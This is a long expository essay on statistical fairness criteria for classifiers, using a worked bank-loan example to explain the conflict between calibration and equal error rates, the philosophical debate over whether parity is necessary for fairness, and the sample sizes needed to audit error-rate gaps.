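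Stewart and colleagues proved that base-rate tracking is also incompatible with the balance conditions unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. This follows from McNamara's equation, with average scores in place of approval rates. If defaulters average x in both groups and good payers average y, the gap between the groups' overall average scores is (y − x) times the gap in their base rates. Base-rate tracking requires these two gaps to be equal. When base rates differ, that is possible only if y − x = 1, so that all defaulters score 0 and all good payers score 1. McNamara had proved the same result for two groups in 2019 under another name. Stewart and colleagues reached the same impossibility when they compared ratios of average scores to base rates instead of differences.

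### Keeping calibration and equalising one cost

Another approach is to keep calibration and require less equality between the error rates. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out how much equality remains possible. They define the generalised false-positive rate as the average score of people with Y = 0, and the generalised false-negative rate as the average of one minus the score among people with Y = 1. In the bank's case, both generalised rates are 0.32 for group A. For group B, the generalised false-positive rate is 0.36 and the generalised false-negative rate is 0.55.

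For a calibrated score, the equation (1 − p)x = p(1 − y) fixes the ratio of the false-positive rate x to the false-negative rate 1 − y, and that ratio depends on the group's base rate p. Each group therefore has only one quantity to adjust, so the decision maker can equalise one measure of error between the groups, such as the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate or a weighted sum of both. Pleiss and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, equalising two different measures while keeping calibration is impossible unless prediction is perfect.

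To equalise the chosen cost, they assume that the score for the worse-predicted group is already as good as it can be. The only option left is to make the other group's score worse, as follows:

1. Compute the chosen cost in each group. Suppose the bank chooses the false-positive rate, which is 0.32 in group A and 0.36 in group B.
2. Compute what the cost would be in the better-predicted group if everyone in it simply received the group's base rate as a score. In group A everyone would score 0.50, so the cost would be 0.50.
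3. Find how far the cost has to move towards that value. The required share is (0.3645 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32), or about 0.25.
4. Choose that share of the better-predicted group at random and replace their scores with the base rate. About 247 of group A's 1,000 applicants would get a score of 0.50 instead of 0.80 or 0.20.

Group A's score stays calibrated, because half of the people chosen at random would repay. Its defaulters' average score is now 0.36, the same as group B's, and its good payers' average falls from 0.68 to 0.64. Nothing changes for group B, so this is levelling down, and the people in group A whose scores become less informative are chosen at random. Pleiss and colleagues raise both objections, but they also proved that, under their assumptions, no other method can meet the two requirements with fewer errors.

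Sometimes even this is impossible. Suppose the bank wants to equalise the false-negative rate, which is the nearest thing to equal opportunity. Good payers in group B have an average score of 0.45. If the bank withheld every score in group A, good payers there would still average 0.50, and the bank couldn't lower that average to 0.45 without breaking calibration.

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three datasets:

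| Task | Groups | Cost to equalise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | women, men | false negatives | possible, but with more error overall and a wider gap in false positives |
| Heart condition | middle-aged, older adults | false negatives weighted three times as heavily as false positives | possible with little change, because the costs were already close |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Black, white defendants | false positives | impossible |

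Matching failed in the COMPAS case for the same reason it failed for the bank's false-negative rate. Even replacing every white defendant's score with the white base rate would have left white defendants who did not reoffend with a lower average risk score than Black defendants who did not reoffend. The method of Hardt and colleagues at least approximately matched both error rates in all three datasets, but the adjusted scores were no longer calibrated.

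Equalising one error rate can widen or narrow the gap in the other. Pleiss and colleagues write that it necessarily widens the gap, as it did with the income data, but in the bank's case equalising the false-positive rates narrows the gap in false-negative rates from 0.23 to 0.18. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend choosing either calibration or equal error rates instead of a compromise between them, and improving predictions for the group with the higher error where possible.

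### Weaker conditions, different stakes and equal predictive values

Nielsen and Stewart found a weaker form of calibration, called "spanning", that is compatible with equalized odds. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. This rules out scores that are systematically too high or too low, such as giving everyone in group B at least 0.5 when only 40% would repay. In one of their examples, two groups of three people have base rates of 1/3 and 2/3. Everyone with Y = 1 scores 2/3 and everyone with Y = 0 scores 1/3, so the balance conditions hold. Spanning also holds, because each base rate equals either the lowest or the highest score in its group.

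Spanning is compatible with equalized odds, but it requires very little. A yes/no classifier satisfies it whenever each group receives at least one yes and one no, because the scores 0 and 1 span every base rate. Nielsen and Stewart accept that spanning is weak by itself but argue that it is hard to game in combination with equalized odds, since nobody can guarantee equal error rates without knowing the true outcomes. However, a bank that ignored its data and approved a random 30% of each group would satisfy spanning and, in groups this large, come very close to equalized odds. So the two conditions together don't replace calibration, which gives a lender a score it can read as a probability.

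The impossibility theorems treat base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) let people choose their own Y in response to the classifier. In their model, complying with a requirement places some burden on each person, and a favourable decision is worth r, which they call the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by TPR − FPR, so people comply if r × (TPR − FPR) is at least as large as their burden. An institution can then equalise the error rates by random adjustment and set different stakes for the two groups so that the same share of each group complies. This makes the base rates equal, and equal base rates and error rates give equal precision.

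In one example, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. With no reward, 50% of the lower-cost group and 16% of the higher-cost group comply. A reward of 1/(TPR − FPR) for the higher-cost group alone raises its compliance to 50%. With the bank's common error rates, that reward would be about 3.3 standard deviations of cost, so a weak classifier requires large differences in stakes. Penn and Patty proved that whenever one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, only unequal stakes can equalise compliance. If the cost distributions cross, equal stakes can be enough, and in another of their examples the same reward brings both groups to 84%. But in some cases the only equal stakes that work punish compliance, and in their example these reduce compliance in both groups to 16%.

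The model removes the statistical conflict by attaching different consequences to the same decision. The bank, for instance, would have to offer approved applicants in group B better terms. Penn and Patty limit the model to behaviour that people can still change, such as paying taxes. It therefore applies only partly to loan repayment, which is only partly a choice, and doesn't apply to a defendant's past record or a medical diagnosis.

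Someone unconvinced by these ways around the conflict could give up equal error rates and instead require a decision to imply the same chance of repayment in every group, but that also has drawbacks. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study this criterion, called sufficiency. It requires equal precision and an equal false omission rate, which is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. A single threshold on a calibrated score usually violates it. At present the bank's false omission rates are 100/500 = 0.20 in group A and 160/580 = 0.28 in group B.

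Benger and Ligett work out which pairs of precision and false omission rate each group's scores can produce if decisions can be random, then search the pairs that both groups can reach. The most accurate pair is always on the edge of this shared region. It is usually inside at least one group's own region, where no simple threshold can produce it, so some decisions for that group must be random.

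For the bank, the best precision and false omission rate that both groups can share are group B's current values, 0.57 and 0.28. To match them in group A, the bank would have to approve about 94% of that group's high scorers and 58% of its low scorers. It would lend to 325 of group A's 500 defaulters, up from 100. Overall accuracy would drop from 73% to about 63%, below the 65.5% that the bank achieves under equalized odds.

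The bank's score takes only two values in each group, which limits the possible decision rules. Real scores take more values, and the losses in accuracy that Benger and Ligett report are much smaller. On FICO credit scores for Black and white borrowers, treating the groups separately without a fairness constraint gave an accuracy of 88.2%, with a precision of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers. Their method gave both groups a precision of 0.91 and a false omission rate of 0.23, with an accuracy of 86.8%. In predicting income for men and women from Californian census data, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. The method can also pick the rule that departs least from equalized odds among all those that satisfy sufficiency, and that rule's accuracy was often close to the best available.

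## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The bank approves 80% of group A's good payers and 60% of group B's. Someone who objects to this gap could be making any of three claims. The strongest is that fairness requires equal error rates, so the gap alone proves that the bank treats group B unfairly. A weaker claim is that the gap is evidence of unfairness, which an investigation might confirm or rule out. The third is that the bank should have to close the gap because of the good this would do, even if nothing unfair caused it.

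Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that much of the trouble with fairness criteria comes from misunderstanding what they can establish. Calling a classifier unfair because its error rates differ assumes that parity (equal error rates) is necessary for fairness, while calling it fair because it was trained under a parity constraint assumes that parity is sufficient. Parity can't be sufficient, since a bank that refuses every applicant achieves it. Fleisher defends only the claim that fairness criteria can provide evidence about whether a classifier is fair. A regulator could still impose parity for its effects, without believing that it is either necessary or sufficient for fairness.

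### One cutoff, two true-positive rates

In 2018, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel made the main statistical objection to requiring equal error rates. In their view, the least promising person a fair rule accepts should be equally promising in every group. A rule can meet this standard and still have unequal error rates, because those rates also depend on people far from the cutoff.

The bank's rule passes their test because it applies the same 50% cutoff to a calibrated score in both groups. The true-positive rates differ because 80% of group A's good payers have that group's higher score, 0.80, while only 60% of group B's good payers have that group's higher score, 0.57. The other 40% of group B's good payers are among the 580 people with a score of 0.28, which is below the cutoff.

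To close the gap, the bank would have to treat some people worse than others whose prospects are no better. The cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse a random quarter of group A's high scorers. The bank would then turn away 125 people who each have an 80% chance of repaying, while lending to all 420 people in group B who each have a 57% chance.

Error rates can also change because new people apply, even if the bank treats existing applicants the same way. Suppose 300 more people from group B apply who have no chance of repaying, and the bank gives them a score of 0 and refuses them. The group's false-positive rate falls from 180/600 to 180/900, or 0.20, the same as group A's. Now suppose 400 more people from group B apply who are certain to repay, and the bank approves them. The group's true-positive rate rises from 240/400 to 640/800, or 0.80, which also matches group A's.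 The bank now satisfies equalized odds without having changed any decision about the original applicants, including its refusal of 160 people who would have repaid.

This is a strong objection to the idea that parity is necessary for fairness. It has less force against the other two claims, because a calibrated score with a single cutoff can hide serious mistreatment. Suppose the bank threw away its data on group B and gave everyone in the group a score of 0.40, the group's base rate. The score would still be calibrated and the cutoff would still be 50% for everybody, but the bank would refuse all 1,000 people, including 400 good payers. The group's true-positive rate of 0 would reveal the problem. Long (2020) criticises parity in *Fairness in machine learning*, but accepts that people can complain if someone chose a calibrated procedure to make their group worse off.

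The phrase "risk is distributed differently" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that people in the two groups really do differ in how likely they are to repay, or that the bank knows less about one group, so that group's scores are closer together. In the example, group B's scores are closer together than group A's, as they would be if its credit files contained little information. A lender can use the information it has fairly and still be at fault for not having more.

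### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to settle whether fairness requires parity with an example meant to leave no suspicion of unfairness. Everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

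The argument has a simple structure:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm satisfies it.
2. The coin algorithm is perfectly fair.
3. The coin algorithm can violate the criterion.
4. So the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Hedden supports it by pointing out that the algorithm uses only the label, which is clearly the relevant fact and has nothing to do with which room someone is in. No other algorithm could be expected to predict as well.

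For the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, 10 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm nevertheless violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers:

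| What the criterion equalises | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate divided by false-negative rate | 3 | 1 |
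| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Equal opportunity fails in the first row, and equalized odds fails in the first two. Only calibration within groups holds, because each score is the coin's true chance in both rooms. One example doesn't prove that calibration is necessary for fairness, so Hedden argues for it separately. If a score meant different chances in different groups, using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

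The failures here occur because room A's coins have strong biases, while room B's are close to fair and therefore hard to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the same point, but this example has equal base rates, so it goes beyond the impossibility theorems.

Hedden argues that even if prizes and penalties depended on the guesses about coins, nobody would suffer for being in a particular room. This answers the objection that the guesses can't be unfair because nothing depends on them. The same argument applies to any algorithm that predicts loan defaults, if each score is the person's true chance of defaulting and applicants are assigned to two rooms by lot. The error rates may differ between the rooms. Society may have treated some of these people badly, but the algorithm doesn't treat anyone badly because of their room.

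Hedden admits that the example is unrealistic, and its improbability matters. Random sorting would produce this exact division of the 40 people about once in 138 billion attempts, and with thousands of people in each room it would leave almost no gap in error rates. A large gap between two large groups is therefore good evidence that membership is connected with something the score picks up or fails to pick up, whereas room membership in Hedden's example is connected with nothing. One counterexample is enough to show that parity isn't always necessary. But someone could still hold that parity is necessary when membership has shaped people's lives and records, as race has, and the example can't test that narrower claim.

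### Whether people are like coins

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They accept the argument about coins but deny that it applies to most machine learning. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender cannot watch one applicant take out a thousand loans, so it has to predict from the records of similar people. They leave open the possibility that parity is necessary for predictions based on other people's records.

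The reply identifies a real difference but doesn't fully answer the argument. In the version with loan applicants, the algorithm could have learned from other people's records, and assigning the applicants to rooms at random still wouldn't make the algorithm unfair to the people in either room. So reliance on other people's data can't be what makes parity necessary.

A more important difference is that a real score leaves out information about the applicant. In Hedden's coin example, the label contains everything there is to know about a coin's chance of landing heads, so no research could improve the prediction. His loan version likewise supposes that each score is the applicant's own true chance. An actual score of 0.28 is an average over everyone whose file looks similar, and some of those people may be excellent risks. If such people are more common among the low scorers of one group,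 the score serves that group worse, and better data could help them.

### Long's case against equal false-positive rates

Long argues that fairness in risky decisions depends on the threshold, and that the threshold should depend on what the errors cost. If refusing an applicant is worth nothing either way, a lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above

loss on a default / (loss on a default + gain on a repaid loan)

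This is the reasoning behind the bank's 50% cutoff, and it does not depend on base rates. Different thresholds for different groups can be right only if errors harm the groups by different amounts. Long's example is that pretrial detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities. To justify approving group B's low scorers this way, the bank would have to count refusing a good payer as more than 2.6 times as bad as lending to a defaulter.

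On this view, calibration matters because a miscalibrated score produces different risk thresholds for different groups, even when the cutoff score is the same. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but a 60% chance for Black defendants, and a court detained everyone who scored 8. A Black defendant with that score would have a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for a white defendant.

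Long argues that unequal false-positive rates do not show unfairness. The main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is the right grade 80% of the time in both sections. But 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 get a B, a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2, a rate of 40%.

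Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student in section 1 who deserved an A. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. A disparity that gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group gives nobody a complaint, and so it isn't unfair. Students can even be better off in the group with the higher false-positive rate. If the teacher had graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 (25%) were wrong, Filbert would have been better off in section 2, although its false-positive rate would still have been higher (40% against 15%).

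Whether Filbert has a reason to prefer section 1 depends on something the example leaves out. The same teacher marked down 10% of the A papers in one section and 40% in the other, and there are at least two ways this could have happened. The A papers in section 2 may have been less obviously good, in which case Filbert's paper would have got a B anywhere. Or the teacher, knowing that section 2 was weaker, may have read its papers with more suspicion. Then the same paper might have got an A in section 1, and Filbert has a serious complaint even though Bs are equally reliable in both sections. The lender in Hardt and colleagues' profiling case behaves like the suspicious teacher, giving two people with identical financial records different scores because of their groups. (The example is also not fully calibrated. An A is the right grade 90% of the time in section 1 and 60% of the time in section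 2.)

Long treats the use of group membership as evidence as a separate question, and it is separate in the sense that error rates can differ between groups even when a rule doesn't use group membership. In another of the examples, the organisers of a caving trip exclude people with long strides because they are probably too tall. The rule may wrongly exclude half of the shorter men and a fifth of the shorter women, even though it uses only stride length, which predicts height equally well for both sexes. But, as with the profiling and wealth cases, the error rates alone can't distinguish this rule from one that penalises men directly, so the gap is still a reason to investigate.

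Long also argues that parity can lead to implausible recommendations. Suppose a government pays a benefit to people with a high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County had the higher base rate, so equal false-positive rates would require a higher cutoff for them, and fewer would receive the benefit. The example shows that parity doesn't always favour a disadvantaged group, but fairness may still give some reason to raise the cutoff. If the benefit is meant for people who would otherwise be rearrested, COMPAS would miss 48% of those who are white and 28% of those who are Black, and the white defendants it missed might reasonably object.

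Long attributes part of parity's appeal to cases without uncertainty. If the organisers of a trip know that 150 people are short enough to go but have only 120 places, each person should have the same one-in-five chance of being left out, whatever their sex. A lender can't hold a lottery like this among the applicants who would repay, because it doesn't know who they are. It can equalise their chances only by treating applicants with the same prospects differently.

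Long accepts that false-positive rates matter indirectly. A high rate means many harmless people in one community are in jail, and the damage to families and neighbourhoods may grow faster than the number of errors. That harm would be a reason to raise the threshold for that community.

### Belief, action and the balance between errors

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives error rates a larger role. Hellman argues that equal precision and calibration concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is mostly about how to act, which also depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be. For example, a doctor treats a baby for rabies after a bat gets into the house, despite thinking infection very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find John liable in a civil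 one.

A decision maker's view of how bad each kind of error is should affect the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction. If an algorithm has a high ratio for Black defendants and a low one for white defendants, someone seems to be applying the airport's standard to Black defendants and the court's standard to white defendants. Hellman therefore proposes comparing this ratio across groups.

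This comparison is weaker than equalized odds. A bank that made both kinds of error 10% of the time in group A and 40% of the time in group B would pass it. It can also mislead, as Hellman concedes, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel, because the ratio depends on who is being judged as well as on how much evidence the judge demands. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court with unchanged standards would produce a very different ratio. In the loan example, the bank uses the same 50% cutoff for everyone, but the false-positive rate divided by the false-negative rate is 0.20/0.20 = 1 in group A and 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 in group B. The difference could wrongly suggest that the bank minds wrongful refusals less in group B.

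Hellman concludes that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. One suspicion is that the data are wrong. Police may arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, so arrest records would exaggerate the difference in offending. A large disparity in errors is a reason to pay for better data. The other suspicion is that the data are accurate but reflect an earlier wrong, and that using them would add to it. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict correctly, but it harms them further because of what someone else did to them.

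The division between belief and action is too sharp, because decision makers act on what they believe. In Long's example, the court with the miscalibrated score needlessly detains more Black defendants because it relies on the score's inaccurate risk estimates. But the case for treating the disparity as evidence doesn't depend on that division. It also explains why the same gap means more when the group has a history of being mistreated, which the people in room B do not.

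Fleisher extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. Whether a violation is evidence of unfairness depends on what people already know about the system and its setting. Calibration is often a poor test because ordinary training tends to produce it anyway, so an auditor learns little from finding that a system is calibrated.

### Comparing people who are equally qualified

Much of the dispute is about which people a fair procedure should treat alike. In *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019) propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their group. This principle leads to equalized odds if a loan is justified by whether the applicant will in fact repay, and to a single threshold if it is justified by the applicant's chance of repaying, given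 the available evidence.

A third answer revises equalized odds, and its defenders regard the revised version as a demand of procedural fairness. It replaces the later outcome with whether the person is qualified when the decision is made. Among qualified people, the expected chance of being classified as qualified must be the same in every group. The same must hold among unqualified people. A qualification may be a disposition, such as having a true chance of repaying a loan that is above the bank's threshold, whether or not the person ends up repaying.

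The coin example does not count against the revised criterion. If a qualified person is someone whose coin is more likely than not to land heads, room A has 12 qualified people and room B has 10, and the algorithm classifies everyone in both rooms correctly. Predicting heads for a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads is no longer a mistake if the coin happens to land tails. For the same reason, the objection about clear and unclear cases does not apply to the revised criterion when the decision maker knows each person's true chance.

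The revised criterion also captures the worry about thin files. Suppose everyone in group A and all 420 high scorers in group B have exactly the chance that their score indicates. If group B's 580 low scorers all have a true chance of 0.28, the bank refuses no qualified person in either group and satisfies the criterion. Suppose instead that 145 of them have a true chance of 0.80 and the other 435 have a chance of about 0.10. The average is the same, and the tables of decisions and outcomes can be the same, but the bank now approves every qualified person in group A and only 420 of 565, or 74%, in group B.

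Nobody can check the revised criterion from those tables. An auditor would need to know each applicant's true chance of repaying, and if the bank knew that, it would already have used it. The revised criterion also still conflicts with calibration in ordinary cases. It is a plausible account of what the good payers in group B are owed, but a regulator would still have to use the original error rates as a rough indication of whether they are getting it.

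### Comparing similar people

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, modifies the criteria differently, by having an auditor use matching before comparing error rates or precision. Matching is a statistical method that selects or reweights people so that the two groups resemble each other in other respects. Beigang argues that the modified versions of equalized odds and equal precision no longer conflict. The conflict arises only when base rates differ, and matching people on everything that bears on the outcome should make the base rates equal.

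Honenberger, Ola and colleagues tried this on 8,732 COMPAS records in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (2024). In one test, they paired 1,000 Black defendants with 1,000 white defendants, matching them on sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge.

| Gap between Black and white defendants | All records | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.22 | 0.08 |
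| False-negative rate | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Matching removed most of the difference in error rates, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were still more likely to get a high-risk rating in every dataset the researchers built. Just over half of the matched sample had no prior convictions, compared with 29% of the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues warn that matching can introduce biases of its own.

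The harder problem is deciding what to match on, because someone must settle much of the moral conflict before matching can remove the mathematical one. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) discusses an example from the philosopher Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student with a 3.7 grade average at a mostly Black school. He might be compared with a white student who has the same average, or with one who has a higher average, on the theory that Jamal would have done better without the obstacles he faced. Choosing between them requires a view about which obstacles were unfair. Matching people on prior convictions requires a similar judgment if the police watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. And if the bank matched applicants on the length of their credit history, the comparison would no longer reflect the thin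 files that may be causing group B's trouble.

### Whether calibration is necessary

Critics of parity usually keep calibration as the only statistical requirement of fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges each applicant without regard to sex, and it correctly identifies 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

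| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 of 320 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| Share of those judged qualified who are qualified | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

The committee satisfies equalized odds, but its favourable verdict means something very different for men and for women. Researchers test for bias in hiring by sending employers applications that are identical except for a male or female name. Such a test would find no bias in this committee, and most people would also consider it unbiased. Lippert-Rasmussen infers that one of three claims must be rejected: that a lack of calibration isn't unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, or that the two settings are alike in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen is unsure which to reject but leans towards the claim about sentencing.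 Rejecting that claim would allow courts, at least in principle, to adjust for unequal error rates.

Suppose the committee gave men five extra points for being men. This would bring its verdicts closer to equal reliability. If calibration were necessary for fairness, men could still complain of bias until the bonus was large enough to make the verdicts equally reliable. Lippert-Rasmussen rightly finds this hard to believe.

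A defender of calibration could correctly reply that the example concerns yes/no verdicts, for which Hedden also rejects equal precision. But the difficulty remains if the committee wants to report each applicant's chance of being qualified. It would have to report 84% for the men it approved and 27% for the women it approved, and so use sex as evidence. Hedden considers a similar case with unlabelled coins, where everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance, so a calibrated prediction has to depend on the room. Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against using group membership. Anyone who finds that rule more compelling has a reason to doubt that calibration is always necessary. The related paper *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates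 define fairness.

### Imposing parity anyway

Hedden allows that parity may be a sensible requirement even if it isn't necessary for fairness. A fair prediction can feed into a harmful practice, and that is sometimes a good reason to modify the algorithm or stop using it. But Hedden would usually look first for a remedy outside the algorithm. Congestion charges, for example, burden poor drivers more. A city could exempt them, but traffic would increase, so it would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, the bank might keep its rule while the government subsidised loans for group B or paid for fuller credit records.

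The weakness of this advice is that the people who can change the algorithm often can't change anything else. A bank regulator doesn't set taxes, and a legislature that could help group B directly may not want to. Hedden accepts that adjusting the algorithm may then be the best available option, but denies that fairness requires it.

The case for imposing parity then depends on the market. It is stronger if lenders can cheaply learn more about the group they predict badly, because the requirement gives them a reason to do so. It is also stronger if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a bad loan. It is weak if the score already uses everything anyone could find out, because predictions could not improve and the bank would keep turning away people with an 80% chance of repaying for as long as the rule lasted.

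## Measuring the gap in error rates from data

An auditor comparing a classifier's error rates across groups needs to know each person's group, their true outcome and the classifier's decision about them. The data should come from people who were not in the training data. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove that a model with nearly equal error rates on its training data can have a wider gap in the population, and that this gap can grow with the number of candidate models training could choose from.

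The calculation itself is short:

1. Sort the people into four cells by group and true outcome. In the loan example, the cells hold 500 good payers and 500 defaulters from group A, and 400 good payers and 600 defaulters from group B.
2. Work out the share of each cell that the classifier approved. These are the four rates: 0.80 and 0.20 in group A, 0.60 and 0.30 in group B.
3. Compare the groups' rates for the same outcome. The true-positive gap is 0.20 and the false-positive gap is 0.10.
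4. Calculate an interval for each gap, to allow for chance.
5. If a single number is needed, take the larger gap, which is 0.20.

Woodworth and colleagues use the larger gap, but other papers combine the two gaps differently. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) adds them, which would give the bank 0.30. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) averages the signed gaps, weighting each by the share of people with that outcome. In the example, 45% of applicants are good payers, among whom group A does better by 0.20, and 55% are defaulters, among whom group B does better by 0.10. The average is 0.45 × 0.20 − 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.035, because the two gaps largely cancel. A reported "equalized odds gap" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula, and an auditor should publish all four rates.

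### Sampling error and the tolerated gap

For two groups with rates r and cell sizes n, the usual 95% interval is:

gap ± 1.96 × √( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B )

Here n is the number of people in the cell, not in the whole group. For the true-positive gap, the square root is √(0.16/500 + 0.24/400) = 0.030, so the gap is 0.20 ± 0.06. For the false-positive gap, it is √(0.16/500 + 0.21/600) = 0.026, so the gap is 0.10 ± 0.05. If the 2,000 applicants are a random sample of the people the bank will judge, chance is a poor explanation for either gap.

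Often no useful classifier can achieve exactly equal error rates in a sample, because each rate is a whole number of people divided by the size of the cell. If group B had 401 good payers instead of 400, its true-positive rate could match group A's only at 0 or 1. A sample also cannot verify that the rates are equal in the population. Equal sample rates are compatible with a small real gap, and a classifier with no real gap will almost always show one in a sample. With cells the size of the bank's, the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps would average about 0.03 by chance alone.

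Woodworth and colleagues therefore replace equality with a tolerance, α. They call a classifier α-discriminatory if its larger gap is at most α, and they propose a test that flags a classifier if the larger gap in the sample exceeds α/2. The test makes the right call with probability above 1 − δ, both for classifiers with no gap and for those with a gap of α or more, if the sample size satisfies

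n > 16 × log(32/δ) / (α² × min P)

where the logarithm is natural and min P is the share of the population in the smallest of the four cells. For a tolerance of 0.05, a 5% risk of error and a smallest cell of 10%, the bound is 16 × 6.46 / (0.0025 × 0.1), or about 414,000 people.

Ordinary intervals suggest a far smaller number. If each group's cell for one outcome holds 10% of the sample, about 31,000 people are enough to measure that gap to within 0.025, whatever the rates are. The bound is about 13 times larger because its proof guards against several kinds of bad luck at once:

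- Errors in the two groups' rates partly cancel on average, but the proof assumes that they add up in full. It therefore needs every rate to be accurate to within 0.0125, which doubles the sample.
- The proof allows for a cell turning out half as large as expected, which doubles the sample again.
- The remaining factor of about 3.4 comes from an inequality that holds for any true rate and any cell size, and from dividing the 5% risk among all the ways the test could fail.

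With the bank's 2,000 applicants and a smallest cell of 20%, the guarantee covers only gaps of 0.51 or more. The bank's gap of 0.20 is smaller than that but more than six times its standard error, so the bound is no reason to dismiss it. The bound is more useful for showing how an audit's required sample size scales. Halving the tolerance quadruples the sample, and halving the smallest cell doubles it.

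This makes small, overlapping groups hard to audit. Suppose group B includes 50 immigrant women, of whom 20 are good payers and the bank approves 12. Their gap with group A's good payers is also 0.20, but the interval is now ±0.22, so an auditor can't rule out equality. Searching many such groups for the widest gap can also turn up false disparities. If 20 groups of this size all had a true rate of 0.60, the observed rate in at least one would usually differ from it by 0.2 or more by chance. If the smallest cell is 1% of the population, the bound in the previous example rises to 4.1 million people.

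### Outcomes seen only after approval

A larger sample doesn't help if outcomes are missing because of the decisions being assessed. The bank knows the outcomes only of the 920 people it approved, so the true and false positive rates computed from its records are both 1 in each group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always 0. A lender could therefore report perfect equality in good faith even if the rates differ among all applicants.

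One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions distort the measured gap. In group B, 160 of the 580 refused applicants would have repaid. If a model predicted 232, and its predictions for group A were right, the measured true-positive rate for group B would be 240/472 = 0.51 and the gap would grow to 0.29. If it predicted 116, the rate would be 0.67 and the gap would shrink to 0.13. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the size of this distortion depends on each group's refusal rate as well as on the model's errors. A bank that tunes its decisions to the measured gap may therefore exploit the model's errors without treating anyone better.

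*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that predictions learned from approved applicants can replace the missing outcomes of refused applicants only under an assumption. The usual assumption is that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would repay equally often. It fails if loan officers also relied on something they didn't record.

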